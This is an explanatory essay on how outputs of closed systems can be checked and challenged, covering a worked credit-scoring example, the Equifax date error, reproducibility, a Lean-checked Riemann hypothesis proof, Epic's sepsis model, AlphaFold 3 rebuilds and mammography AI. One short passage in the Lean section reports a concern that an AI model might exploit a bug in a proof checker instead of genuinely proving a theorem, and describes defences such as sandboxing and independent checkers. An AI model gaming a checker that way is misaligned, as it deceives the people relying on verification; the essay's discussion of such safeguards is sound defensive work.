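# Checking and Challenging the Outputs of Closed AI Systems

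## What must be kept and shown for an output to be challenged?

A closed system is a computer system whose code, weights or training data outsiders cannot inspect, even if they can use it. Most credit-scoring models are closed, as are the leading commercial language models and some of the programs that forensic laboratories use to calculate how strongly a DNA sample points to a suspect. Scientists now use these language models in published research, and the companies that make them issue their own reports on how safe they are. Someone who is denied a loan or loses a court case because of a closed system's output may well want to know whether the output was right, but the system's owner usually will not let that person inspect it.

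An owner can publish one part of a system and withhold another. The code is the program text. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, which determine how it turns an input into an output, and the training data are the examples it learns them from. Prompts and settings are what an operator adds when putting the model to work, such as standing instructions to a chatbot or the cut-off below which a lender refuses a loan. Case records show what data the system held about a particular person on a particular day and what it returned. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual scoring of how much the developers of large AI models disclose, found the companies most opaque about their training data, the computing power used in training, and the use and effects of their models after release. Companies averaged 58 points out of 100 in 2024 and 40 in 2025, but the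 2025 edition added new indicators and new companies, so the two averages are not fully comparable.

Owners usually give one or more of four reasons for secrecy. A model loses commercial value once rivals can copy it. Publishing training data and case files can breach the privacy of other people described in them. Some models could help a malicious user do serious harm if anyone could download and alter them. And people who know exactly what raises a score can increase theirs without becoming a better risk.

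### One refusal, four possible faults

A hypothetical lender scores applicants with a very small model. Everyone starts at 500. The model adds 2 points for each $1,000 of yearly income and 1 point for each month since the last missed payment, and subtracts 5 points for each change of address in the past five years. The lender requires a score of at least 620. One applicant's file lists an income of $46,000, 40 months since a missed payment and four address changes, so she scores 500 + 92 + 40 − 20 = 612, and the lender turns her down.

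An input check tests whether the system had the right data about the case. Suppose the applicant earns $51,000 but a clerk mistyped the figure. With the correct income, she scores 622 and gets the loan.

A version check tests whether the output came from the declared model and settings. Suppose her file is correct, but the lender announced a new version in January that deducts only 3 points per move, and the server is still running last year's version. Under the declared version she scores 620, which is just enough.

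A computation check tests whether the system computes what its specification requires. Suppose the system should count the months from an applicant's last missed payment to the day she applies, but a programmer has left in a fixed end date nine months earlier. The program counts 40 months instead of 49, and the applicant doesn't get the score of 621 she should have had.

A validity check tests whether the method gives accurate answers for cases of this kind. Here the data, the version and the arithmetic are all correct, and the method does give 612. But the applicant is a nurse who moves with each hospital contract, and among people like her, moving house is unrelated to repaying a loan. Without the penalty for moves, she would score 632. Real systems have made this type of mistake. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, cite the use of health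 costs as a stand-in for health needs, which costs may not capture well.

| Check | Fault in the example | Score without the fault | Can the applicant find it without the code? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Income of $46,000 on file, really $51,000 | 622 | Yes, if the lender shows her the file |
| Version | Server runs last year's model | 620 | Only with the declared point table or the lender's log |
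| Computation | Program counts months to a fixed date | 621 | Only with the point table, or if the file shows the figure "40 months" |
| Validity | Moves do not predict default for people like her | 632 | No, and the code would not help her |

All four refusal letters would give the same number. If the lender published its point table, the applicant could redo the sum by hand and get 620 or 621 instead of 612, but she still could not tell an outdated model from a programming mistake. How much she can find also depends on which form of her data she sees. She could spot the mistake by counting the months if her file listed the derived figure of 40 months, but a file that listed the date of her missed payment would look correct. To find the validity fault, she would need to know whether a large number of other borrowers with four moves repaid their loans, which no single applicant knows.

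A real case close to the fixed-date example involved Equifax, one of the companies that compile credit files on most American adults. According to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB)'s *Consent Order* (2025), which Equifax accepted without admitting or denying the findings, the company changed the code on a scoring server on 17 March 2022. Certain models then used a fixed date instead of the current one to work out date-based facts, such as whether a consumer had ever been 60 days late on a credit card. The fault lasted until 8 April. By Equifax's count, more than 600,000 people received scores at least 10 points too low, and 139,000 lost 25 points or more. During those three weeks, a consumer with a wrong score could have checked her credit file and found every entry correct.

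Lenders sometimes send an explanation instead of the file. A common kind is the counterfactual explanation, which describes a change in the inputs that would have changed the result. In the invented case, "with $4,000 more income you would have reached 620" is true, and an applicant who earns $51,000 would see at once that something is wrong. "With two fewer moves you would have passed" is also true, but it would not help her find the mistyped income. Huang and Grote discuss a similar case, in which a mortgage applicant's debt-to-income ratio is wrong because of a clerical slip, a faulty formula or old data. They conclude that no procedure for choosing explanations can be relied on to identify the faulty entry, and that for input errors it is easier and better to show the applicant her record and ask whether it is right. They add that the lender chooses which true explanation to send, and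 that its interests differ from the applicant's.

### What the code would tell her

Suppose a regulator made the lender publish its code. Strictly speaking, the invented model's code is one instruction, which is to multiply each input by its weight and add the results to 500. If the lender withheld the weights, which are 2, 1 and −5, the applicant still could not check anything.

A large trained model has the same gap on a far greater scale. *microgpt*, released in February 2026 by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, is a single file of 200 lines of Python that trains a small language model and then generates text with it. Karpathy writes that the file holds the full algorithmic content of what such a model needs and that "everything else is just efficiency." The same algorithm produces text that looks like names when trained on a list of first names, and something like recipes when trained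 on recipes. Someone who has read all 200 lines understands how models of this type learn but cannot tell from them what a particular model will output, because that depends on its weights, which nobody wrote by hand.

A reviewer who also had the weights could run the model on the applicant's data and check whether it produces 612. If the model has billions of weights, the reviewer could do little more than that, because nobody can tell from the weights why the applicant was refused. The reviewer still couldn't tell whether the score is valid, because evidence about repayment lies outside the model.

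Code is still useful, because much of any scoring system is ordinary program text that fetches data, works out dates and compares the result with a cut-off. The CFPB found that Equifax had introduced test code on a live server, and someone who had read the changed lines carefully could probably have spotted the hard-coded date.

### Getting the same answer again

If the lender runs the applicant's file through the same server again, it will get 612, whichever of the four faults is present. Reproducibility means getting the same output or finding again from the same materials and procedure, but the word is of little use unless the reader knows what stayed the same. Researchers have also used it in contradictory ways. *The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility* (Gundersen, 2020) surveys definitions and reports that one author uses "reproducibility" for repeating an experiment with changes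 and "replicability" for repeating it without them, while others use the two words in nearly the opposite way.

Under one definition, an experiment is reproducible if independent investigators can reach the same conclusions using the documentation the original team shared. Whoever repeats the work must therefore say what counts as the same result and whether they relied on a written description alone or also used the code, the data, or both. For a program that sorts pictures into cats and dogs, a repeat is outcome reproducible if every picture gets the same label as before. It is analysis reproducible if some labels differ but the same statistical test still shows that the program beats its rival. It is interpretation reproducible if a different test leads to the same conclusion.

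The loosest of these can be the most valuable to a scientist, since a conclusion that survives new code and new data is less likely to depend on some accident of the original. Gundersen therefore sees little value in having another person rerun the same program on the same hardware. But the applicant missed by 8 points, so a repeat that put "people like her" around 610 would not help her, though it would satisfy many researchers. She needs the exact output, and she needs a repeat in which the suspect part changes. Correcting the income and running the model again is an input check. Running the declared version is a version check, and having someone else write a new program from the specification is a computation check. A validity check requires new evidence about who repaid.

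Repeating a computation exactly takes more than the same code and data. Gundersen explains in *Improving reproducibility of artificial intelligence research to increase trust and productivity* that the result also depends on the operating system, software libraries and hardware, and that differences in these can change an outcome enough to reverse a conclusion. A lender that replaces its server in May may be unable to repeat a score from March unless it recorded the old server's hardware and software.

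### Records that someone else can judge

An output is reviewable if enough was recorded, and can be shown, for someone else to judge how it came about. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, apply this idea to the whole process, not only the model. They divide the process into four stages (commissioning, model building, decision-making and investigation) and ask what an organisation should record at each, including what people did and decided. For the decision itself, it should record inputs, outputs, model versions and times. A reviewer can use these records to begin checking the applicant's income, the model version and the arithmetic. But somebody chose the penalty for moving house long before she applied, so only records from the earlier stages could show who chose it, on what evidence, and whether anyone tested it on people who move for work.

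Cobbe and colleagues want organisations to keep information that is relevant, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible to the person who has to use it. They do not want organisations to keep everything, because that carries its own risks. They do not specify what a record should look like in detail. Brandes (2026) argues in *Record Sufficiency* that a reader needs the answers to ten questions about a single decision, including what material it rested on, who or what decided, under which rule, what the result does not establish, whether anyone can derive it again, and where and on what grounds to challenge it. These questions are meant for decisions that call for judgment, and Brandes thinks an ordinary event log is enough where nothing was unsettled. A log seems enough for applying a cut-off of 620, but if the applicant sends in a payslip and her employer's return shows a different figure,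 somebody has to decide which to believe, and the ten questions apply to that decision.

Existing formats can fall well short. Brandes compared the ten questions with the form that online platforms use to report content removals to a public European Union database. The form covered four questions in full, two in part and four not at all, and one of those it left out was how to challenge the decision. Of 25 real reports, each from a different platform, only two filled any of the four gaps in their free text. The sample is small, and a language model did the coding, which Brandes checked.

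Brandes points out that a record can also be complete but false, and that any procedure that reads only the record will give the same verdict on an honest one and an invented one of the same form. To tell them apart, a reviewer has to look at something else, such as the payslip itself or a log held by a party the lender does not control. The worry has some basis in a survey Brandes cites, by Chappidi and colleagues, of 100 practitioners, some of whom described co-workers adjusting the timing and content of records or falsifying them.

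### From an objection to a repair

A challenge is a formal objection to an output, made to someone with the power to change it or its consequences. Asking for advice is different. If the lender tells the applicant to earn $4,000 more and reapply next year, it is helping her with a future application and assuming that it was right to refuse this one. Huang and Grote call that recourse. They also distinguish the evidence a challenge may need to trigger a review from the evidence it may need to overturn the output. A payslip that shows $51,000 is enough to trigger a review, and a corrected score of 622 is enough to overturn the refusal. A payslip that showed $48,000 would have justified a review just as well, because there would still have been an error, but the corrected score would have been 616 and the refusal would have stood.

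Explanations of how a model works give a challenger only weak grounds for contesting a decision. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) ranks four levels of grounds by how strongly each supports overturning a decision, and finds that explanations provide only the lowest two, even when combined with human intuition. At best, they show that the model is wrong about some case close to the applicant's. Other evidence can provide stronger grounds, such as evidence that several equally accurate models disagree about the same person, which is called predictive multiplicity.

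Someone also has to hear the challenge. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) recommends an accessible channel and an impartial reviewer. Under its proposal, the provider could not decide which cases the reviewer may take or withhold the record from the reviewer, and people could see how a decision leads to a remedy. A refused applicant's legal rights are a separate matter and vary considerably by country.

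Correctability means that an error, once shown, leads to a changed output and to repair of the other cases it affected. Repairing the other cases is harder than it looks. If the invented lender finds the fixed date in its program because one applicant complained, it has to work out whom else it refused in those months, and it can do that only if it kept their inputs and scores. Equifax corrected its date error within about three weeks, but its public statement came on 2 August, nearly four months after the fix (Singhal, 2022, *Equifax provided inaccurate credit scores for millions of consumers seeking loans*). *Equifax settles complaint of coding error impacting scores* (National Mortgage News) reports that about 76,000 New Yorkers' scores fell and that the company later settled with the state for $725,000. In another error from the same month, Equifax duplicated disputed debts in 46,400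 files. It fixed the code on 12 April but, the CFPB found, took until at least November to finish removing the duplicates, and found 10,000 older ones in the process.

Equifax normally hides a deleted entry and keeps a trace of it, so that its system can recognise the entry if a creditor sends it again. The CFPB found that Equifax had erased some entries completely, which left nothing to stop the errors from coming back. When consumers complained about a returning entry, Equifax treated the complaint as new, and its staff had to piece together earlier disputes from several systems. The CFPB ordered the company, which handles about 765,000 disputes a month, to keep a single record of each dispute for three years, including everything the consumer and the creditor sent in, every change to the file and the outcome.

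## When can a scientific result be checked although the model behind it is withheld?

The refused applicant depends on the lender's records because the number 612 can't be checked on its own. Scientists also publish outputs of closed systems, and outsiders can check some of these without the owner's help. A mathematical proof can contain everything a reader needs to verify it. A forecast that a patient will fall ill can be compared with what happens to the patient. If the makers of a system describe it well enough, another team can build its own version and test whether it performs as well. Some published results allow none of these checks, so readers mostly have to trust the makers.

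### A proof from a closed model

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with the company's AI model, Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the points at which a certain function equals zero. Knowing where they lie helps mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. Alpöge published 17 million lines of Lean rather than an ordinary paper (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). Lean is a programming language that expresses mathematical arguments so precisely that a computer can check them. Alpöge explained that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*), which is more than any referee could have read.

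*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Ordinary papers leave out steps that experts can fill in, and occasionally a missing step turns out to be false. Lean's kernel, a small program at the centre of the system, accepts a theorem only if every step of the proof follows from the definitions, the axioms and the theorems it has already accepted. Checking the steps takes no insight into the subject, so a computer can check an argument that no person yet understands.

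The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day. (Mathlib is the main shared library of mathematics written in Lean.) By then dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same raw proof file, and several checking programs, written by different people in different languages, had accepted it. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that a checker called nanoda took about 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and a newer one, con-leche, took just over three minutes on 64. Anyone whose computer has about 50 gigabytes of memory can download the file and repeat the con-leche run.

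*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes a separate check on servers at the University of Waterloo, which also ended without errors. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a rewritten proof of about 76,000 lines, which also passed Rubinstein's checks.

Sutherland and Rubinstein both ran their checks with Claude Code, which is made by the company whose model helped find the proof. The verdicts came from the checking programs; relying on Claude for them would have been a serious weakness. Both men also posted what others need to repeat the runs without Claude.

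The checking programs can themselves have bugs. Breitner (2026) writes in *Riemann con leche* that AI models became very good at finding such bugs during 2026, and that some people feared a model might exploit one instead of proving the theorem. Breitner has not seen a model try this unless someone asked it to. But the worry led him to write con-leche, which comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof, provided that ordinary set theory is sound. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same class as deliberately deceptive code. For such code it recommends building the proof in a sandbox, a sealed-off part of the computer, and then checking an exported copy outside it, where the original code can no longer interfere.

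### What people still have to read

A checker establishes that the code proves the statement written in it, but a person has to decide whether that statement is the one mathematicians care about. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives a two-line example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. It states that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ is never equal to cⁿ. This is false in Lean, where the natural numbers include 0, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still compiles the statement because it is well formed, and would reject only an attempted proof of it.

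Mathlib defines the Riemann hypothesis in one line, as the statement that if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor of the form −2(n + 1) for a natural number n, then the real part of s is ½. Because n starts at 0, the formula gives −2, −4, −6 and so on, where mathematicians have long known that the function is zero. A reader who knows some number theory can compare this line with a textbook in a minute.

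That line was also in place well before the proof. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) reports adding the zeta function and a formal statement of the hypothesis to Mathlib, and experts in Lean and in number theory have since vetted the statement. So Alpöge did not choose the statement he had to prove. The community put Mathlib's statement into a separate file, and two independent tools confirmed that his code proves exactly that statement.

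Other formal statements are harder to read. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture rests on more than 10,000 lines of definitions that Mathlib does not yet contain. In October 2026 the company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, and the definitions behind its statement fill about 5,600 lines of an AI-generated library. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all of them carefully. He adds that the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it. This is reasonable, since a garbled version of a true theorem will usually be false and so have no proof. But the proof is weaker evidence than a reader's check of the definitions would be.

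Sometimes the Lean code released with a paper does not state the paper's main theorem. In October 2026 OpenAI released several hundred mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. By Buzzard's count, the code for about 38 of those neither states nor proves the main theorem. One paper claims to settle Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code proves Corollary 5.4 rather than the conjecture. OpenAI had never said that the code proved the conjecture, but someone who read only that the paper "comes with Lean code" could easily have assumed the conjecture had been checked.

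Readers also have to look at the axioms, which are the statements Lean accepts without proof. A dishonest or careless author could declare the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom, and Lean would then accept a one-line proof of it. Lean also lets authors leave a proof unfinished by writing "sorry" in place of a missing argument. One command lists every axiom a theorem depends on, and either problem would show up in that list. For Alpöge's theorem, the list has three entries, all standard in Lean and used by most working mathematicians without thinking about it. Roughly, they are that two statements which imply each other count as equal, that one can pick an element from any non-empty collection, and that one can treat related objects as the same object.

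Williams writes that the proof could be wrong only if all the checking programs had unnoticed bugs. The Lean manual lists slightly more assumptions, including that the sandbox is secure and the theorem is stated correctly. None of these assumptions leaves much room for doubt, because several checkers were written separately and the theorem's statement is short.

### Why nobody needed the model

None of the checks used Claude's weights, its prompts or a record of Alpöge's work with it, and the communities' certificate does not mention Claude. Of the four checks from the lender's case, the input check and the version check have no purpose here. The kernel checks a line the same way whether a student or any version of Claude wrote it, and whatever Claude had read beforehand, so the proof would be just as good if Anthropic deleted the model.

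A result can also be checked when the public has never been able to use the model. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* announced that an unreleased research version of Claude had raised the lower bound on the share of the zeta function's zeros known to satisfy the Riemann hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%. Anthropic published the paper together with a proof that a computer can verify.

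A lack of computing power can still prevent people from checking a proof. Buzzard tried to compile Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which is 13 million lines long, but his machine ran out of memory. He told the company that he could not vouch for anything until he had seen the code compile, and it gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. It is not ideal for a check to depend on equipment lent by the company being checked. Publishing an exported proof file, as Sutherland did for the Riemann proof, largely removes the need to borrow equipment.

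The Lean files cannot be used to check claims about the model, such as how much of the argument came from Claude and how much from Alpöge, how many attempts failed first, or whether the model could do something similar again. They also do not explain the proof. Rubinstein is writing a guide to it in the style of ordinary number theory, with help from three AI systems. The version of 22 November is 265 pages long and still rests on thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove outright.

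### A forecast set against what happened

Very few scientific outputs come with a proof. If a hospital's computer gives a patient a sepsis score of 40 out of 100, logic cannot show that the score is correct. But within days the patient either develops sepsis or does not, and a hospital with thousands of scores and outcomes can compare them.

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic, a company that sells electronic health records, released a model that warns staff about patients at risk. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it, although Epic kept the model proprietary. Wong, Otles and colleagues tested it on past records from the University of Michigan's hospital in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021). The records covered 38,455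 hospital stays by 27,697 patients, and sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays. The stays took place between December 2018 and October 2019, according to HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021).

The researchers measured accuracy by the area under the curve, which is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient who developed sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who did not. Random guessing would get 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic had reported values between 0.76 and 0.83, but in Michigan the model got 0.63. At the alert level the researchers examined, it flagged 18% of all hospital stays and still missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis.

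Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reported at the time that Epic disputed the study. The company objected that hospitals are supposed to tune the model before they rely on it. But a badly chosen alert level cannot explain most of the gap in the area under the curve, because that measure covers all possible alert levels.

The two sides had also counted different things as sepsis. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that it defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considers imprecise and of little clinical meaning. The main weakness of checking a forecast against events is that somebody has to decide what counts as the event and when it began, so a vendor and a hospital can both work honestly and reach different figures. The vendor's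 figure may be correct under its own definition but not tell doctors anything they need to know.

Other hospitals got very different results with the same model. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside studies with values ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. The Michigan result therefore did not prove that the model failed everywhere, but it did show that a hospital could not rely on Epic's own figures to predict how well the model would work there.

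In 2022, Epic replaced the model, a regression with the same fixed coefficients for every hospital. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes the new version as an ensemble of decision trees that each hospital trains on its own patients, with a clinical definition of sepsis as the target. The revision also dealt with a problem in the original, which used antibiotic orders to predict sepsis. Doctors who order antibiotics usually suspect an infection already, so an alert that relies on the order gives them little new information.

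Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the new version on 227,091 hospital encounters in four health systems. The old version kept running silently throughout, so they could compare the two on the same patients.

| | Epic's own figures | Outside studies |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1 (2018) | 0.76–0.83 | 0.63 in Michigan in 2021; 0.47–0.83 across several studies; 0.65–0.84 in the 2026 comparison |
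| Version 2 (2022) | 0.83–0.86 | 0.82–0.92 across four health systems |

This time the company's figures held up, but the paper attributes them to a video meeting with two people at Epic in February 2025. A hospital would have had no document to look them up in.

The new model also raises many false alarms. If a hospital sets it to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 74% and 87% of the encounters it flags do not involve sepsis. Staff have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case that begins within the next 12 hours. The score that catches 60% of cases was 14 in Michigan and 37 at Emory, in Georgia, so a hospital that copied another's setting could miss far more patients than it expected. On Epic's advice, the researchers left out patients who became septic within an hour of arrival and before a blood count was available. This removed 30% of the sepsis cases in Michigan, and the model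 had no reliable score for any of those patients.

The good results may be partly due to the alerts themselves, which were live during the study. A doctor who sees an alert may order the cultures and antibiotics that later make the patient count as a sepsis case, so the alert would have helped produce the outcome the model predicted. The researchers found that sepsis rates did not change after the switch, which makes a large effect of this kind unlikely.

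To do this, the researchers needed scores, outcomes and the freedom to publish, but not Epic's code or training data. Only Epic's customers had all three. The Michigan study came out about three years after the model's release. Fixing the problem has taken longer, and according to Epic, as of August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version for live predictions, while more than 100 organisations still ran the old one.

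### Rebuilding AlphaFold 3

AlphaFold 3, made by Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs, predicts the three-dimensional shape that proteins take up together with other molecules, including DNA and possible drugs. Biologists can test a single prediction by determining the real structure in a laboratory and comparing the two. To test the whole system, they have to run it on hundreds of molecules of their own choosing. Nobody outside the two companies could do that when *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson et al., 2024) appeared in *Nature* on 8 May 2024. The paper included pseudocode, which describes the method step by step but cannot be run on a computer. DeepMind also offered a web server, but at first it allowed only ten predictions a day and did not accept most drug-like molecules.

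More than 1,000 scientists signed an open letter to *Nature* protesting that it would take months to turn the pseudocode into a working program, and that the journal had failed to enforce its own rules on code. Roland Dunbrack, who helped write the letter, had refereed the paper and had asked for the code without getting it. *Nature*'s editors replied in an editorial that the rules allow them some discretion and that they wanted companies to keep publishing research in journals. They also cited concerns about biological misuse. Within days of the paper's appearance, DeepMind promised to release the code for academic use within six months, and it released it on 11 November 2024. Anyone can download the program for non-commercial use, but academics have to apply for the weights, and DeepMind decides who gets them.

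By then several groups had built their own versions. Baidu released HelixFold3 and the start-up Chai Discovery released Chai-1 before DeepMind's code came out. A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed with Boltz-1 a few days after it, and ByteDance with Protenix. Chai-1 succeeded in 77% of cases on a standard test of whether a model places a small molecule correctly in a protein, against the 76% that DeepMind had reported for AlphaFold 3. That is good evidence for the paper's main claim, since people with no stake in DeepMind's success had followed its method and reached about the same accuracy.

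The rebuilds matched AlphaFold 3 less closely in FoldBench, a 2025 comparison on structures that appeared after the models' training data ended. AlphaFold 3 did better on most tasks, with an especially clear lead on antibodies and the molecules they bind to. Such a gap is hard to interpret because the rebuilding team may have had less computing power, made a mistake, or worked from an incomplete description. Ligo Biosciences, a small company also attempting a rebuild, reported what looked like errors in the published pseudocode, such as missing connections between layers, that a reader of the paper alone could not have noticed. The company had to correct them before training went well.

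A rebuild also does not reproduce the original's outputs, because two teams that train the same design will end up with different weights. Chai-1 and AlphaFold 3 can therefore disagree about a particular protein even though their average scores agree. In Gundersen's terms, a rebuild can support the same conclusion without giving the same outcome. That is enough to check a claim about a method, but it would not help a chemist who wants to know whether one structure from DeepMind's server is right.

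A rebuilt model can also reproduce a weakness in the original. In *Have protein-ligand co-folding methods moved beyond memorisation?*, Škrinjar and colleagues (2025) tested AlphaFold 3 and several of its imitators on about 2,600 protein structures with bound small molecules, all newer than the training data. All the models did much worse when the binding site was unlike anything they had trained on. Close agreement between the models had not revealed this weakness. Finding it required new laboratory data and, for AlphaFold 3 itself, the weights that DeepMind had at first withheld.

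The rebuilding teams had two advantages that outsiders often lack. The pseudocode was detailed, despite its errors, and most of the training data came from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of structures contributed by laboratories around the world over decades.

### The mammography system that outsiders could not test

*International evaluation of an AI system for breast cancer screening* (McKinney et al., *Nature*, 1 January 2020) reported that a Google Health system read mammograms more accurately than the radiologists who had originally read them. On images from 3,097 American women, its rate of false alarms was 5.7 percentage points lower and its rate of missed cancers 9.4 points lower. On images from 25,856 British women, the differences were 1.2 and 2.7 points. Google did not release the code or the trained model.

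Outsiders could not run the system, so they could not compare its outputs with what happened to their own patients. Even if they could have run it, a fair comparison would have needed years of follow-up, because some cancers that screening misses are only found long afterwards. Rebuilding the system was no easier, because although researchers could apply for access to the British images, Google had licensed the American ones from a hospital group on terms that did not allow it to share them.

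In October 2020 *Nature* published an objection by Haibe-Kains and colleagues, *Transparency and reproducibility in artificial intelligence*. They argued that the study left out training details that another team would need, and that it had much less scientific value without the code. They thought patient privacy was a poor reason to withhold the code, which contains no patient data. Where the data cannot be made public, they wanted at least some qualified independent investigators to have access so they could verify the analysis. That would be controlled access in the sense that named people could inspect the data under conditions.

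McKinney and colleagues replied that they had no right to release the American images and that patients' privacy had to come first. They said much of the unpublished code would be of little use to anyone else because it only moved data and managed training on Google's internal computers, and that the central parts built on software that was already public. They published an addendum with more of the training details.

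The reply is convincing about the images but weaker on the code. Readers had to accept Google's judgement that the missing parts did not matter, and Ligo's experience with AlphaFold 3 suggests that small omissions can matter a lot. The reply barely addresses the trained model. Google could have let a few hospitals run the system on their own archives without sharing any American mammograms or code. Google had some reason for caution, because regulators treat such software as a medical device, but research agreements with hospitals are a fairly ordinary way to handle that.

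Later studies of other systems show why an outside test was worth having. *Use of artificial intelligence for image analysis in breast cancer screening programmes* (Freeman et al., 2021) reviewed the evidence then available. In three large retrospective studies covering 36 AI systems, 34 were less accurate than a single radiologist. Small studies had reported better results, but the larger ones did not replicate them.

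Stronger evidence for AI in screening came from MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden that assigned more than 100,000 women either to the usual reading by two radiologists or to a reading supported by Transpara, a closed commercial product. The final results, published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, compare how many cancers appeared between one screening and the next. These are mostly cancers that screening missed or that grew fast. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the group with AI and 1.76 in the other, which was enough to show that the new procedure was no worse. The trial can't confirm or refute Google's figures from 2020, but it shows that a mammography system can stay closed and still undergo a demanding test if its owner lets clinicians use it with their patients.

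### What journals ask for when code or data stays secret

*Nature* and its sister journals require authors to make data, code and materials available to readers without undue restrictions, and to tell the editors about any restrictions when they submit. If new code is central to a paper's main claims, authors must give it to editors and referees who ask for it. Editors may reject a paper if they find the reason for withholding code insufficient. Under rules of this kind, *Nature* accepted the AlphaFold 3 paper with pseudocode instead of code. *Science* also expects a paper's data and code to be available at publication, and asks authors to settle any exceptions with the editors beforehand. At both journals, editors can grant exceptions, and readers learn of them from a statement at the end of the paper.

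Medical journals often rely on reporting checklists. The 2026 sepsis study followed TRIPOD+AI, a checklist for prediction models. Authors who use it are asked to state whether their data and code are available, but they can meet this requirement by stating that neither is.

The Transparency and Openness Promotion Guidelines, revised in 2025, are standards that journals can adopt in whole or in part. They set three levels for sharing code. At the lowest, authors need only state whether the code is available. At the middle level, they must deposit it in a trusted repository, and at the highest, someone independent must certify that they have done so properly. Journals can separately ask for someone to rerun the code and obtain the reported results. This last option is the most useful for closed systems, because a reviewer bound by confidentiality could rerun an analysis that the public will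 never see. It is also the most expensive, and a journal would have to find someone with the necessary computers.

### Matching the check to the claim

Which of these checks is available depends on what a paper claims, and one system can lead to several kinds of claim. To check that a theorem is true, a reader needs only a formal proof and an understanding of the statement. Readers can also check other answers that are hard to find but easy to verify, such as the factors of a large number, without access to the model. The claim that a model proves hard theorems is about the system, and a single correct proof supports it only weakly because outsiders do not know how many attempts failed.

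Someone other than the model's owner can check forecasts and diagnoses against what happened, provided they have both the outputs and the outcomes. This works best when the event is clear and comes soon. Predictions of sepsis can be checked within days and predictions of breast cancer within years, but a check on a prediction about the next fifty years comes too late to help anyone who has to decide now. To check a claim that a certain design reaches a certain accuracy, others can rebuild the model, but only if the description is complete and the training data is public or replaceable.

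Some outputs come with no proof to check, and no later event will show whether they were right. This is the case when a sociologist has a commercial chatbot sort 10,000 interview answers by mood. People can label a sample by hand and compare the results. A reader can also try to repeat the run, but that is harder when the company changes the model. Cryptographers can in principle prove that a particular hidden model produced a particular output. The proof would confirm which version the sociologist used and that the computation was done correctly, but the labels could still be wrong.

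## Can an outsider get the same answer again from a closed model?

Suppose the sociologist had the chatbot label her 10,000 interview answers in March. In September a critic sends the same answers to the same chatbot and gets a different label for 900 of them. The sociologist may have made a mistake, or the labels may differ because language models choose their words partly at random and their arithmetic varies slightly with the number of other customers using the server. The company may also have updated the model, or the hidden instructions and filters around it. If the company has withdrawn the model, the critic cannot repeat the work.

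### Chance and rounding

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every possible next token a score, and the software turns the scores into probabilities and draws a token at random according to them. Users can often set a "temperature", which controls how much chance matters. The software divides each score by the temperature T, so a token with score z gets a probability proportional to e^(z/T). If the only candidates are "sad", with a score of 2, and "angry", with a score of 1, the model answers "sad" 73% of the time at T = 1 and 88% of the time at T = 0.5. At temperature zero, the software always takes the token with the highest score.

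At T = 1, two runs on this interview answer will disagree 39% of the time (2 × 0.73 × 0.27), even if the model hasn't changed. We therefore can't conclude much from the critic's 900 different labels without knowing how many labels would have changed if the sociologist had rerun the job an hour later.

Users can get different replies to the same prompt even at temperature zero, which should prevent this, because computers round numbers and the order of additions can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds 1,000 and 4 first, it gets 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Real computers keep more digits, but a language model does an enormous number of these additions for every token. Sometimes the two best tokens have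 almost the same score, and a small rounding difference can change which one the model picks.

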